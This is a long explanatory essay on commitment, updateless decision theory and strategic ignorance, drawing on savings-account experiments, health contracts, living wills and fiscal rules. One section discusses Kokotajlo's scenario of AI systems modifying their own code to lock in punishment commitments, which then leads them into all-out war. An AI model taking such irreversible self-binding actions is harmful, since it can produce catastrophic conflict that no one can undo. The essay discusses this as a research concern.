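"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, and clock time is only a helpful metaphor for it. If one negotiator seals his final demand on Monday and the other writes hers on Friday without having heard of his, neither has moved second. If she instead hears of his demand on Thursday, she moves second and will probably give way.

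A negotiator can also learn about her opponent just by thinking. If she reasons carefully, she may work out that he has probably made a final demand, which can weaken her position as much as hearing about it would. She therefore has a reason to stop thinking early and commit based on a vague first impression. Unlike the nervous flyer in an earlier section, who took a tranquilliser because he expected to reason badly, she cuts her reasoning short because she expects to reason well and act on the result.

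The race to commit can leave everyone worse off. Suppose drivers meet at random in a large population, and each commits whenever committing does better than waiting. The share who commit will settle at 10%, because committing does better than waiting below that share and worse above it. At 10%, everyone averages −0.10, whereas everyone would get 0 if nobody could commit, and one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash. Kokotajlo points out that, in general, such agents would benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but benefit individually from committing sooner.

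An agent doesn't have to be aggressive to cause a disaster. In one of his examples, two AI systems think about game theory for a little while, and each then modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and become locked into all-out war.

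The amount in dispute can be small. Suppose an agreement can give the first system any amount x up to 100, and the second then gets 100 − 0.3x. The Nash solution gives 100 to the first and 70 to the second, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 77. If the first system follows Nash and the second follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, the first considers 100 a fair request, but the second considers any request above about 77 bullying. The second would lose only about 7 by accepting 70, but it has made itself unable to accept.

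Kokotajlo considers the objection that agents this clever would see the disaster coming. He replies that they have a reason to learn more before doing anything drastic, but the pressure to commit makes them act sooner than they otherwise would, so they may not yet be wise when it matters. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that they do happen, especially where there is no government, and that people are bad at binding themselves. A friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it. An AI system might be able to commit by altering its code. He says he holds this strong claim weakly and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

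A driver can discourage early commitment without promising to drive on every time. Suppose he swerves for a committed opponent nine times out of ten and drives on otherwise. Committing now gets her an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.10, which is worse than the 0 she would get if both waited. So a small chance that he drives on is enough to deter her, at least if she learns of it before she commits. If she has already committed, this rule gets him an average of −1.90, while swerving for certain gets him −1. He would therefore prefer to swerve once he sees her coming, so he has to bind himself to the rule beforehand. That means he is also trying to commit first, though to something less dangerous than always driving on.

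### Paying after a lost coin toss

Decision theorists study the same conflict in a simpler setting, where one agent chooses and someone else predicts its choice. In a thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

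Before the toss, committing to pay is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450,

and refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying simply loses $100. An ordinary agent then refuses, and because the predictor can tell that it would, it also gets nothing on tails.

The agent has learned how the coin landed and no longer counts the $1,000 it might have received, but its values haven't changed. Learning alone can therefore make past and future selves diverge, without any temptation or impatience.

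The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If he is right with probability a, an agent that pays averages 500a − 50 dollars and one that refuses averages 500(1 − a). Paying is better when a is above 55%, so an agent that nobody can predict has no reason to pay.

The agent could bind itself before the toss by giving $100 to a friend with orders to hand it over on heads. It would not need the friend if it chose *updatelessly*. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to, judged by its *prior*, the probabilities it held before it learned anything more. It pays on heads because the policy of paying was worth $450 under its prior.

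Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calls a similar ability "costless commitment". Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if its choice also determined what every accurate model of its decision process predicts. In one example, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers to take him to town for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can tell whether the traveller is lying with 70% accuracy and leaves him behind if he seems to be, which the traveller counts as a loss of $1,000,000. A traveller who will refuse to pay once in town loses $700,000 on average. One who will pay willingly loses $300,700 on average and doesn't need a contract to make his promise believable.

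This ability is worth more when other people can predict the agent more accurately. Topper simulated populations in which successful types of agent multiplied. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, agents using functional decision theory had no advantage when players could identify each other's type 60% of the time or less. They began to take over at about 65%. They also did well in a version of the predictor's game and in a guessing game. None of the three games is Chicken, where two agents may destroy each other if both stick to what they would have committed to.

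### When learning a digit removes the reason to pay

The same problem arises if the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin. The agent is asked to pay $100 if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, the agent receives $1,000, provided it would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit thinks odd and even are equally likely, so committing to pay is again worth $450.

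Nobody can look up a coin toss in advance, but the agent can work out the digit whenever it likes. If it does so before anyone offers it the game and finds that the digit is even, it will see no reason to commit and will refuse to pay. A predictor who knows that the agent reasons this way will treat it as one that refuses. An agent that acts on whatever it knows therefore has a reason not to do the calculation.

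It may also have a reason to do it, since the digit could be useful for something else. Let g be the chance that the game comes up, and let v be what knowing the digit is worth everywhere else. Staying ignorant is worth 450g dollars and learning is worth v, so ignorance pays only if

450g > v.

If knowing the digit is worth $9 elsewhere, staying ignorant is worthwhile only when the chance that the game happens is more than 2%. At a chance of one in a million, staying ignorant is worth less than a tenth of a cent.

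Negotiators face choices similar to the offer that depends on a digit of pi. A seller who learns that her customer can barely afford the goods may feel obliged to lower the price, and a customer who knows this will make sure that she finds out. She might do better not to look at his accounts, but then she could miss signs that he is about to go bankrupt owing her money.

To decide whether to look, she must calculate v by adding up every use she might have for the information. Like the gambler listing his useful calls, she may leave some out, and then she will stay ignorant when she should have looked. She may also look when she shouldn't, if she overlooks occasions when other people would exploit what she knows.

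### Why exceptions rarely save both benefits

An agent would like to keep the advantage of commitment without giving up the use of the fact. Sometimes it can, by making an exception. The argument that it usually can't goes like this:

1. Knowing a fact helps the agent in some situations and harms it in others. The digit of pi might win it a prize on a quiz show, but lose it $450 on average in the predictor's game.
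2. If the agent could foresee exactly where the knowledge will help, it could commit to working out the digit only there, using it, and then forgetting it at once. It would stay ignorant everywhere else.
3. If the agent could instead foresee exactly where commitment will help, it could commit to paying in those situations and learn the digit for every other purpose.
4. Agents can rarely foresee either. They don't know which situations they will face, how a piece of information will help in them, or even which pieces of information they will have a chance to learn.
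5. So in most cases the agent must give up some of the benefit of learning or some of the benefit of commitment.

Either kind of foresight would be enough. An agent that knew it would meet only one quiz and one predictor could earn both 450g and v. The exceptions are narrow restrictions in the sense used earlier. Never learning the digit is a general restriction, which the agent falls back on when it can't write the exceptions.

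The exception in the second premise depends on deliberate forgetting. A computer program may be able to delete a result, but people find it hard to forget on purpose, just as Schelling noticed that they find it hard to hide things from themselves. The exception in the third premise depends on recognising the right situation. Someone who has committed to paying in the predictor's game will attract swindlers who claim to have tossed a coin that landed heads. An honest offer is worth $450 to him and a swindler's costs him $100, so he loses money on average if fewer than 2 in 11 offers are honest.

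The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is a matter of degree. An agent that can foresee the uses that make up nine tenths of a fact's value can write exceptions for them and lose only the remaining tenth. The argument gives good reason to expect some loss, but it can't establish how much.

Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent must make that decision with all the information in view. If the decision depends on the digit, the agent will ignore the digit when it is odd and use it when it is even, and the predictor will treat it as an agent that refuses to pay. The agent avoids this only if its decision doesn't depend on the digit, in which case it has in effect chosen updatelessly.

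### Knowing the digit and paying anyway

Defenders of updateless choice reply that an agent never needs to stay ignorant. They take learning to mean responding to new information as the past self would have wanted. An updateless agent can work out the digit, use it on the quiz show, and still hand over $100 if the digit is even. On average it gets 450g + v, while an agent that stays ignorant gets 450g and one that acts on whatever it knows gets v. The defenders allow an exception when someone punishes the agent just for learning something, but they expect that person to lose by it too.

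This is a good answer to the argument for ignorance itself, and critics accept it. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but it must still use its prior to decide which of its future acts will depend on what it learns. This is easy for a digit of pi, because almost anyone who hadn't calculated it would think odd and even equally likely. It is much harder for facts about how other agents will behave.

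An updateless driver might have a prior that gives only a 2% chance that the other driver has committed. Under that prior, driving on whatever happens is worth 0.78 and swerving for anyone who has committed is worth −0.02, so the driver's policy is to drive on. If it then sees the other driver throw her steering wheel out of the window, it knows she can't swerve, but it drives on anyway because its policy makes no exception for this. If the other driver is also updateless and has the same prior, they are certain to crash, although neither lacks any information.

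The disagreement is therefore about how far an agent can trust its prior. A defender can point out that an agent with a sensible prior would allow for errors in it, and might gather evidence about other drivers before settling on a policy. This helps with errors the agent has thought of, but a situation it has never conceived of has no probability in its prior. If the agent makes its act depend on evidence about others, it also gives them some power over it, and it must use the same prior to weigh that risk.

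The two sides also disagree about what happens when several updateless agents meet. Their policies fit together only if their priors are similar enough, or at least lead to compatible ideas of a fair bargain. The policies of the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example were incompatible because of a difference of 7. Defenders expect very capable agents to find ways to coordinate. Critics see no convincing argument that the agents' beliefs will converge, and think that agents that fix their policies early may do worse on average in a complex world than agents that keep responding to what they learn. Responsive agents avoid crashes but lose to anyone who commits first. Nobody has established which kind would do better in the long run.

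An agent can choose something between the two extremes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that agents revise their priors when they become aware of new possibilities. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski proposes that an agent think briefly and then choose a policy for using what it works out later.

### Keeping one's own later self in the dark

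Updateless choice doesn't help if the later self has different aims. A smoker who wants a cigarette at midnight doesn't ask what policy he would have chosen that morning. His earlier self may have a reason to keep him ignorant, even if nobody else is involved.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse an agent that can consume something with an unknown effect on its later welfare. The agent can freely learn more about the effect, but its preferences change over time in the way Strotz described, and it can't commit itself to what it will later consume or learn. Carrillo and Mariotti show that each successive self may stop learning once its beliefs reach certain values, and that every equilibrium with this kind of ignorance is strictly better for all the selves than the one in which the agent learns everything.

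A simple example shows why a self might stop learning. Suppose a cigarette gives 10 units of pleasure now and causes later harm that is equally likely to be 12 or 40 units. The past self weighs pleasure and harm equally, while the future self counts only half of the harm. If the future self doesn't know how harmful the cigarette is, it expects 26 units of harm, counts this as 13, and doesn't smoke. If it learns that the harm is only 12, it counts this as 6 and smokes, which is a loss of 2 units by the past self's standards. If it learns that the harm is 40, it doesn't smoke, just as it wouldn't have without learning. Learning therefore leaves the past self 1 unit worse off on average.

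The result reverses if the smaller harm is 4. The future self still doesn't smoke when it is ignorant, but the past self would want it to smoke if the harm turned out to be small, because the cigarette would bring a net gain of 6. Learning is worth 3 on average. Ignorance is useful only when good news would lead the future self to do something the past self would still want to avoid.

Bad news can also do damage. Bénabou and Tirole's *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2001) builds on Carrillo and Mariotti's analysis to explain why people avoid learning about their own abilities. In the model, an agent can make an effort that costs c now and, if it succeeds, brings a benefit V later. Ignoring ordinary discounting, the past self wants the effort made if the chance of success is above c/V. The future self weights the later benefit by β, so it makes the effort only if the chance is above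 c/(βV).

Suppose the effort is studying for an exam, with c = 30, V = 100 and β = 0.6. The past self wants to study if the chance of passing is above 30%, but the future self will do so only if it is above 50%. The student thinks his chance is 60%, and a free practice test would show whether it is 40% or 80%, which are equally likely. Without the test he studies, which is worth 30 to his past self. With the test he studies only if the result is 80%, which is worth 25 on average, so his past self would rather he didn't take it.

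If the test would instead show a chance of either 20% or 100%, taking it is worth 35. Bad news still makes the student give up, but here his past self agrees that he should. As with the photographer's forecast, whether to avoid the test depends on how much it would reveal.

People also try to forget bad news after they have heard it. Bénabou and Tirole assume that the future self at least partly knows that its memory is selective. This limits what forgetting can achieve, because a student who always forgets bad results can't be sure what it means when he remembers none. Suppose there is a 20% chance that his ability gives him an 80% chance of passing, and an 80% chance that it gives him only a 40% chance. If he always suppressed bad news, good news would be useless to him, because he would still have to go by the average, 48%, and would never study. If he were honest with himself, he would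 study after good news, which is worth 10 on average to his past self.

Some people avoid information to restrain a future self, but the paper *Strategic self-ignorance* describes people who avoid it so that they can indulge now without feeling guilty, to the detriment of their future selves. In its experiment with restaurant-style meals, 58% of the subjects chose to ignore free information about calories, and this led those at risk to eat significantly more. When somebody refuses to read a label, an observer can't tell from the refusal alone which motive they have.

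Even a past self with the better motive may have overlooked something. The student who avoided the practice test gained 5, by his past self's standards, because he didn't find out that his chance was only 40%. But he might also have learned from the test that he had been revising the wrong syllabus. If there was a 2% chance of this, and finding out would have been worth 300, avoiding the test lost him an expected 6, which is more than the 5 he gained.

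## What studies of savers, patients and governments show

The gambler with his telephone and the student with his practice test are invented, but economists have also offered restrictions to real people and recorded who accepted them and what happened next. Many of these people benefited, but many others gave up almost at once.

A restriction can fail because something unforeseen happens, because the person misjudged how strong the temptation would be, or because nobody enforces it. These failures are hard to tell apart afterwards, since any of them can leave a savings account empty. To distinguish them, a researcher needs to know when people gave up, what else was happening in their lives, and whether the restriction was enforced.

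### A savings account with a lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a locked savings account at a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Clients chose either a date or a target balance, and normally could not withdraw any money until they reached it. The account paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary account, so clients earned no extra interest for accepting the restriction. The bank offered it to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 (28%) accepted.

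After a year, clients assigned to receive the offer had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group. This average includes people who turned the account down. The gain was about 80% of what clients had held at the start, but under 3% of an average household's monthly income.

A marketer visited another group of clients only to encourage them to save more in their existing accounts. The locked account raised average savings by 288 pesos more than the visit did, a difference that could be due to chance. Clients offered the lock were about 6 percentage points more likely to increase their savings at all than those who got only the visit. The lock therefore probably had some effect, but some of the 411 pesos may have come from the encouragement.

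Few clients used the account much, which the average also doesn't show. About half never made a second deposit, and six of the 62 clients who had chosen a target sum reached it within the year.

Clients do not seem to have got around the lock on their savings. A client saving towards a sum could have borrowed the missing money for five minutes, unlocked the account and repaid the loan, but Ashraf and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone did. The lock's weakness was that it applied only to withdrawals, so clients could stop paying in.

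The bank made exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client had documents to prove it. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. Emergencies may have been rare, and at least half of the accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, about $2, so their owners had little to withdraw. The exceptions did not cover a client who lost her job or whose house flooded.

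Bank balances can't show why clients stopped depositing, because a client who spent the money on a party leaves the same record as one who spent it on medicine.

### A box with a key and a box without one

Dupas and Robinson (2013), in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, tested restriction more cleanly, because two of the savings devices they offered differed only in who held the key. They worked with 113 savings clubs in rural Kenya, whose members regularly pay into a pot that goes to one member at a time. Every participant set a health goal, such as buying a mosquito net, and the researchers randomly assigned the clubs to different ways of saving for it.

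Members of some clubs got a padlocked metal box and its key. In other clubs, a programme officer kept the key and would open the box at the shop once the member had saved enough. Giving members the box and key raised spending on preventive health products by at least 66% and made them 14 percentage points more likely to reach their goal within a year. The box had no effect on the average member when the officer kept the key.

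Dupas and Robinson attribute the difference to members being unable to reach the money, especially when someone fell ill. For example, a member who saves 25 shillings a week for a 250-shilling net needs ten weeks. If a medical emergency comes up in one week out of twenty, she has about a 40% chance of facing one before she can buy the net, and she can't spend her savings on treatment because they are reserved for the net.

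Other clubs tried an account, managed by the treasurer, that members could draw on for medical expenses such as clinic fees. This account also restricted how members used their savings, but it allowed the use they worried about most, and it helped them cope with emergencies. A restriction can therefore work when the future is uncertain if it makes an exception for the unpredictable needs that matter most. Members could plan for this exception because they knew that illness was likely, even if they didn't know who would fall ill or when.

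This also limits what the experiment can show about unforeseen situations. A person who won't lock up her money because her child might get malaria has foreseen malaria. Her reluctance shows the drawback of a restriction when situations are foreseen but uncertain. An emergency that nobody had thought of would not have made her reluctant, although the locked box would have been just as bad for her.

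Weak enforcement probably doesn't explain why the locked box failed. The officers could not make anyone buy the health product after opening the box, but only 6% of people in a later survey thought they could have had the box opened to buy something else. Of those who called an officer, 74% bought the product on the spot.

The box with the key worked even though it hardly restricted anyone. People said that putting money in it made it easier to avoid unplanned spending, including gifts to friends and relatives. Most of the effect seems to have come from the label. About 71% of those offered the box were using it in the first year, and close to 40% still were after three years. According to Dupas and Robinson, only 10% of the people offered the locked account in the Philippines actively used it, and after two and a half years its effect on savings had shrunk to 33%, which was no longer statistically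 significant.

These results favour flexibility for most people, but about 16% of the sample had preferences that reversed over time, and they gained from neither box. They did save when their club set up a separate pot for health products, to which members contributed at every meeting. Members felt social pressure to pay in, and some received their product before they had paid for it in full. So the people with the clearest reason to bind themselves needed something that made them deposit, because a lock on money already saved was not enough.

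The only group that kept saving in the locked box was people who regularly gave money to others and got none back. Dupas and Robinson conjecture that these people faced so many requests for money that being unable to reach their savings was less of a drawback for them. They may also have differed from the others in some way the survey didn't measure.

### Savers who set their own penalties

If the main problem is that people stop depositing, a contract could oblige them to continue. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested such a contract at another bank on Mindanao with 913 people from low-income areas. Marketers helped each person plan to save for a coming expense, such as school fees, by setting a goal and regular instalments. The bank then offered a random half of the sample a contract that made the plan binding. It offered another quarter the kind of locked account that Ashraf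 and colleagues had studied, and it offered the remaining quarter nothing more.

Clients who took the instalment contract chose their own penalty for breaking it, with a minimum of 150 pesos (about a day's wage), or 250 pesos for larger goals. If a client fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and the penalty went to charity.

| | Instalment contract | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
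| Accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Average gain in savings from being offered it | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Clients who kept going | 45% completed the plan | 21% made any deposit after the first |

The instalment contract raised savings almost three times as much as the lock did. John notes that this fits *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, in which the best restriction is a minimum amount of saving in each period. But averages like these can depend on very few people. Including two exceptional savers whom John left out would have raised the effect of the contract from 429 to 585 pesos.

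Despite this large average gain, 63 of the 114 people who signed the instalment contract broke it. Most of them got little in return for the penalty because they had barely begun to save.

A penalty that is too small can leave a client worse off than having no contract, which a loose spending cap doesn't do. Suppose a client expects that giving up her savings plan will feel worth 120 pesos when a payment is due, but it actually feels worth 200. She believes a penalty of 150 pesos will hold her to the plan, but when the time comes she pays the penalty and saves nothing. Without a contract she would still have saved nothing, but she would have kept the 150 pesos. A penalty of 250 pesos would have held her to the plan.

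A client who knew herself better would see that she needed the larger penalty, but might then decide not to sign. If an emergency has a 29% chance of forcing her to stop, a 250-peso penalty costs her about 72 pesos on average. Signing is worthwhile only if completing the plan is worth more than about 100 pesos to her.

### Bad luck or bad judgement

Emergencies may explain why some clients broke their contracts, but they seem too rare to explain every case. People in the sample reported an average of 0.72 emergencies over six months, or about 0.028 a week, from a list that included illness, lost jobs, failing businesses and flood damage. If every emergency forced a client to stop, about 29% would have stopped within twelve weeks, but 55% stopped over the course of their contracts.

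The timing of the defaults fits emergencies even less well. Of the 63 clients who defaulted, 35 paid nothing after the opening deposit, and only 10 kept going for more than five instalments. Random emergencies would have stopped a similar share of the remaining clients each week. To stop 35 of the 63 at the start, the chance of an emergency would have to be about 56% a week, and fewer than one client in a hundred would then have lasted six weeks.

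John therefore thinks that many clients misjudged themselves and chose penalties too small to keep them to the contract. In an earlier draft, John (2015) reports that 80% chose the smallest penalty allowed. She also tried to measure how well people understood their own weakness. She used choices between sooner and later payments to identify people whose preferences reversed, and asked in a survey how tempted they expected to be. Among people whose preferences reversed, those who expected more temptation were less likely to sign the contract and, if they did sign, less likely to break it.

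When the bank offered clients a second round, 33 of the 51 who had completed their first plans signed up, compared with 18 of the 63 who had defaulted. Someone who had chosen well and then had bad luck would have had less reason to refuse than someone whose original choice was a mistake. The second contract wasn't financially binding, but it required a lot of paperwork.

This is good evidence against random emergencies as the main cause, but an unforeseen obstacle that was there from the beginning would also make people stop early. Women made up 94% of the sample, and John's draft suggests that some of them discovered only after signing that regularly setting money aside caused arguments at home. Clients with less say in household decisions were less likely to sign up again. A woman who hadn't expected her husband to object would have stopped in the first few weeks, just like one who had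 overestimated her self-control.

John also cites the economist David Laibson's point that people can be overconfident about their income, their attention or the chance of a shock. Someone who thinks she is very unlikely to lose her job may sign the same bad contract as someone who has never thought about losing it, and the bank's records would look the same in both cases.

Enforcement mattered too, though mainly for the larger penalties. The bank could always collect the minimum penalty because that money was already in the account. A client who chose a penalty of 1,000 pesos and stopped with 300 in the account lost only the 300. Larger penalties were therefore weakest at the beginning, when most people gave up.

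Clients with the locked account did not have to make deposits, so they had no contract to default on. Some still lost money, because a client who had chosen a sum to save and then stopped depositing could not get her first deposit back. After about two years of inactivity, bank fees could start to use it up. People offered the locked account were also 12 percentage points more likely than the control group to have borrowed to pay for the thing they were saving for. This may be because they felt committed to the purchase but the account did not help them save enough for it.

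### Smokers, drinkers and patients

Low follow-through isn't peculiar to savings. John collected results from other studies of people who bound themselves, and several of them concern health.

| What people committed to | Share who accepted | Share of those who followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a nicotine test after six months or losing their savings | 11% | 34% |
| Never going 14 days without visiting a gym, or losing a pledge | 12% | 63% |
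| Prepaid doctor visits for high blood pressure | about 14% | 34% went at least once |
| Payments that depended on passing a blood alcohol test | 49% when free, 32% when costly | 63% |
| A commercial bet on losing weight | Study covered only people who had bet | 20% |

Offering smokers the contract raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, even though two thirds of those who signed failed the nicotine test and lost a small sum, 277 pesos on average. Of the smokers offered the contract, 11% signed and 34% of those passed, so about 3.7% of the whole group signed and passed. If the offer had no effect on the smokers who refused it, most of those who passed would not have quit without it. The contract therefore seems to have helped a few people a great deal.

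Smokers who quit had put much more money at risk than those who didn't, an average of 1,080 pesos. Perhaps the larger stake kept them from smoking, or people already determined to quit were willing to risk more. John's draft does not settle which explanation is right. In the study in her review with notably high follow-through, participants set themselves cautious targets and faced large stakes that they had not chosen.

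These percentages are weak evidence of why people failed. A smoker may fail because he overestimated his willpower, or because a death in the family made the month much harder than he expected. A patient who has paid for a visit to the doctor may feel well on the day and forget to go, which is neither temptation nor an unforeseen event in the usual sense. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to ask people about their lives during the contract, as John did, and also ask them beforehand what they expected.

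Patients can also bind a future self with a *living will*, a document that sets out which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. The usual aim is to control a choice that somebody else would otherwise make, rather than to resist temptation, since the future self may be unconscious. A living will can therefore fail even if the patient knows her own character perfectly.

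Suppose a woman who has watched her mother decline with dementia writes that she never wants to be on a ventilator. A year later she gets pneumonia and can't speak for herself, but she would recover fully after a week on the machine. If her doctors follow the document, she dies because of an instruction she wrote for a different illness. She could have added an exception for pneumonia, but then she would have needed others for accidents, allergic reactions and surgery. If she had instead refused treatment when there is "no reasonable hope", she would have covered more situations but left her doctors to decide what counts as reasonable.

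She could name a *proxy*, a person with authority to decide for her. The proxy will know the diagnosis and can ask the doctors about her chances. She doesn't need to have foreseen the illness, but the proxy must know what she would want, and he may get this wrong or be too upset to act on it.

If a patient receives a treatment that she refused in her living will, the outcome alone doesn't show why. The doctors may never have seen the document, which is a failure of enforcement. Or they may have read it and judged that she hadn't been thinking of a case like this one. A study that counted only how often treatment matched the document would class the second case as a failure, although the patient might have been grateful.

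### Whether people who accept a restriction want to be bound

The studies only partly support the view, common among economists, that demand for a restriction is evidence of a self-control problem. In the first Philippine experiment, women whose preferences reversed over time were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the locked account. Among men, the difference was about 5 points and could be due to chance.

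Ashraf and colleagues have further evidence that some clients liked the lock. By the end of the year, 110 of the accounts locked until a set date had matured, and in all but one the client left the savings in place under a new commitment. Some had balances large enough to earn more interest in another kind of account. But many had only 100 pesos and may have left the money there simply because that was easiest.

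The blood alcohol study offers a stricter test, because some of the drinkers had to give up money to get the payments that depended on staying sober. About a third still chose those payments. That choice is hard to explain unless they wanted help with their drinking.

In John's experiment, however, preference reversals didn't predict who accepted either product. The locked account appealed more to people who were better educated, disliked risk and had more say at home, and perhaps to those whose relatives often asked them for money. John suggests that women used it to keep their savings from other members of the household. Seip's remark that people try to bind others rather than themselves was about politics, but it may also apply to some savings accounts.

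A person may also accept a restriction by mistake. Finding out how often this happens requires measuring both how weak people's self-control is and how weak they think it is. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, developed a way to estimate both. They used it in a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people to investigate whether offers of commitment reach the people they are meant for. It is also unclear whether accepting a restriction takes much self-knowledge. Kurth-Nelson and Redish wrote in 2012 that experiments had shown animals precommitting, and that nobody yet knew how far precommitment depends on insight into one's own future impulses.

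We also can't safely conclude that people who want flexibility face no temptation. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, studies why people who say they value their privacy give away personal data for very little. One explanation is that they give in to an immediate reward and regret it later. Another is that they don't know what companies will do with the data or what harm could follow, so they have no clear risk to weigh against the reward.

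Cofone ran an online field experiment that put a price on both precommitment and flexibility in decisions about disclosing information. People should pay for precommitment if they expect temptation, and for flexibility if they expect to learn more about the risks. Participants preferred flexibility, and Cofone concludes that uncertainty explains their behaviour better than temptation does. He argues that the law should help people revise earlier decisions, for example through the right to have personal data deleted.

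His experiment comes closer than the savings studies to situations that people can't list, because the participants might not know what companies can do with personal data, let alone how likely it is. But people who are tempted and don't realise it may also prefer flexibility, because they see no need to pay to restrict themselves. A smoker who is sure he can stop whenever he likes, for example, would choose flexibility. Prices for the two options can separate temptation from uncertainty only if people know when they will be tempted, and John's results suggest that many don't.

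### Governments that limit their own spending

The number of countries with fiscal rules, which restrict a government's own budget, rose from 7 in 1990 to 80 in 2009, according to Halac and Yared. Of those 80, 60 limited the deficit, 60 limited the debt and 25 limited spending, and many used more than one kind of limit.

Halac and Yared explain that elections can tempt a government to overspend even if no one in it is weak-willed. A party values public spending more while it is in office and can choose what to spend the money on. If it has a 60% chance of being in government in later years, it may count the benefits of later spending at only 60% of their value. A fiscal rule then restrains different people in future governments, who may not feel bound by a promise they didn't make.

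Fiscal rules can't state what to do in every contingency. Some countries have formal escape clauses that let the government suspend a rule for a time. Others just stop following the rule, as Halac and Yared say France and Germany did in 2003. Even without breaking a rule, a government can often change it in time for the next year's budget, so in practice the rule may bind only the current year's budget.

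Government rules are more likely than the contracts in the savings experiments to fail because of weak enforcement. A bank on Mindanao could close a client's account and collect the penalty, but a government that breaks its own rule may have nobody above it willing to enforce one.

It is still difficult to tell why a particular rule failed. Suppose a government suspends its deficit limit after an earthquake and borrows an extra 4% of national income. Repairs may have cost that much, and the rule's drafters had not thought of earthquakes, or repairs may have cost 2%, and the government used the disaster to pay for things it already wanted. The extra borrowing is the same in both cases, and the government knows more about the cost of repairs than anyone who might check.

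A formal escape clause is evidence that the people who wrote the rule expected to have missed something, even if they couldn't say what. An informal breach is a little harder to interpret, because a government that ignores a rule without such a clause may be giving in to temptation or responding sensibly to a situation that the rule handles badly. France and Germany's conduct in 2003 shows that their rule didn't constrain them, but we can't tell from it whether the rule should have.

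Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. Countries typically adopt fiscal rules in response to rising debt, so a country with a rule may borrow more than one without because its debt problem was worse to begin with. Researchers can't assign deficit limits to governments at random, as they assigned padlocks to savings clubs. They could learn something from how borrowing changes after an emergency. If it falls once the repairs are finished, the emergency is a more plausible explanation for the earlier borrowing. If it stays high for years, the government's preferences become a more likely explanation, although a single disaster can also have costs that last for years.

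## Binding the future self by aims, exceptions or judgement

A government can suspend its deficit limit after an earthquake because the limit never took away its power to borrow. A physical restraint, such as a rope or a locked box, would have stayed in place. A past self that worries about surprises can therefore leave its future self's abilities intact and try to influence how they are used. It can penalize exceptions, make a plan and rely on its future self to keep to it, or pass on aims and a way of reasoning that it trusts. None of these methods requires the past self to list future situations in advance, but each requires it to know something else.

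### A price for breaking the rule

Governments often want to promise low inflation and then let prices rise faster once firms and unions have agreed wages on that basis, to boost output for a while. Workers who expect this ask for higher wages from the start, so the government gets the inflation without the extra output. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Such a banker keeps average inflation low but responds badly to shocks, for example by doing too little in a recession.

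Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, examined a government that appoints such a banker but can dismiss him at some loss to itself. Suppose that loss is 20, and that the banker's preferred policy leaves the government 4 worse off than its own policy would in an ordinary recession and 50 worse off in an extreme one. The government accepts his policy in an ordinary recession, but in an extreme one it would rather dismiss him and lose 20 than keep his policy and lose 50. He therefore changes his policy in an extreme recession just enough to keep his job, and the government loses about 20.

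The penalty for dismissing the banker can be neither too low nor too high. If it were 2, the government could get its way in every recession, and its promise of low inflation would be worth little. If it were 100, the banker could ignore even the extreme recession. With a penalty between these, the government doesn't have to define an extreme recession in advance, because whether a recession counts as extreme depends on how large the government's loss is when it happens.

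A price would also have helped the household that set itself a spending cap of £800 and then lost its roof. In that example the future self always wants to spend £200 too much, and the right amount is normally between nothing and £1,000. Suppose it can now break the cap by accepting a penalty K, in the same units as the losses, and that its own loss is the squared distance from what it wants to spend. It breaks the cap when

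(t + 0.2 − 0.8)² > K.

In the most expensive ordinary month, t is 1 and the left side is 0.16. When the roof collapses, t is 5 and the left side is 19.36. Any penalty between 0.16 and 19.36 keeps the future self under the cap in every ordinary month and lets them repair the roof.

| Penalty (K) | Average loss in ordinary months | Loss when the roof collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
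| 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 5.04 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 17.64 |

A penalty of 0.01 is worse than no rule in ordinary months, because the future self breaks the cap in three months out of ten and incurs the penalty each time. A penalty of 20 is no better than a lock. With a penalty of 0.2, the cap takes about 19 ordinary months to make up for one collapsed roof, compared with 1,650 for the cap without an exception.

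The past self can choose that penalty without thinking of roofs. But it has to know how badly its future self will want to overspend in an ordinary month, and be right that a real emergency will matter much more to that self than an ordinary temptation. The drinker who would pay £80 at midnight for a trip worth £10 doesn't meet the second condition, so no penalty would stop him from giving in to cravings while still letting him respond to emergencies. Even in the household, the future self breaks the cap a little too readily. It does so whenever it needs more than about £1,050, while the past self, which counts the penalty as a loss too, would want it to break the cap only when it needs more than about £1,290.

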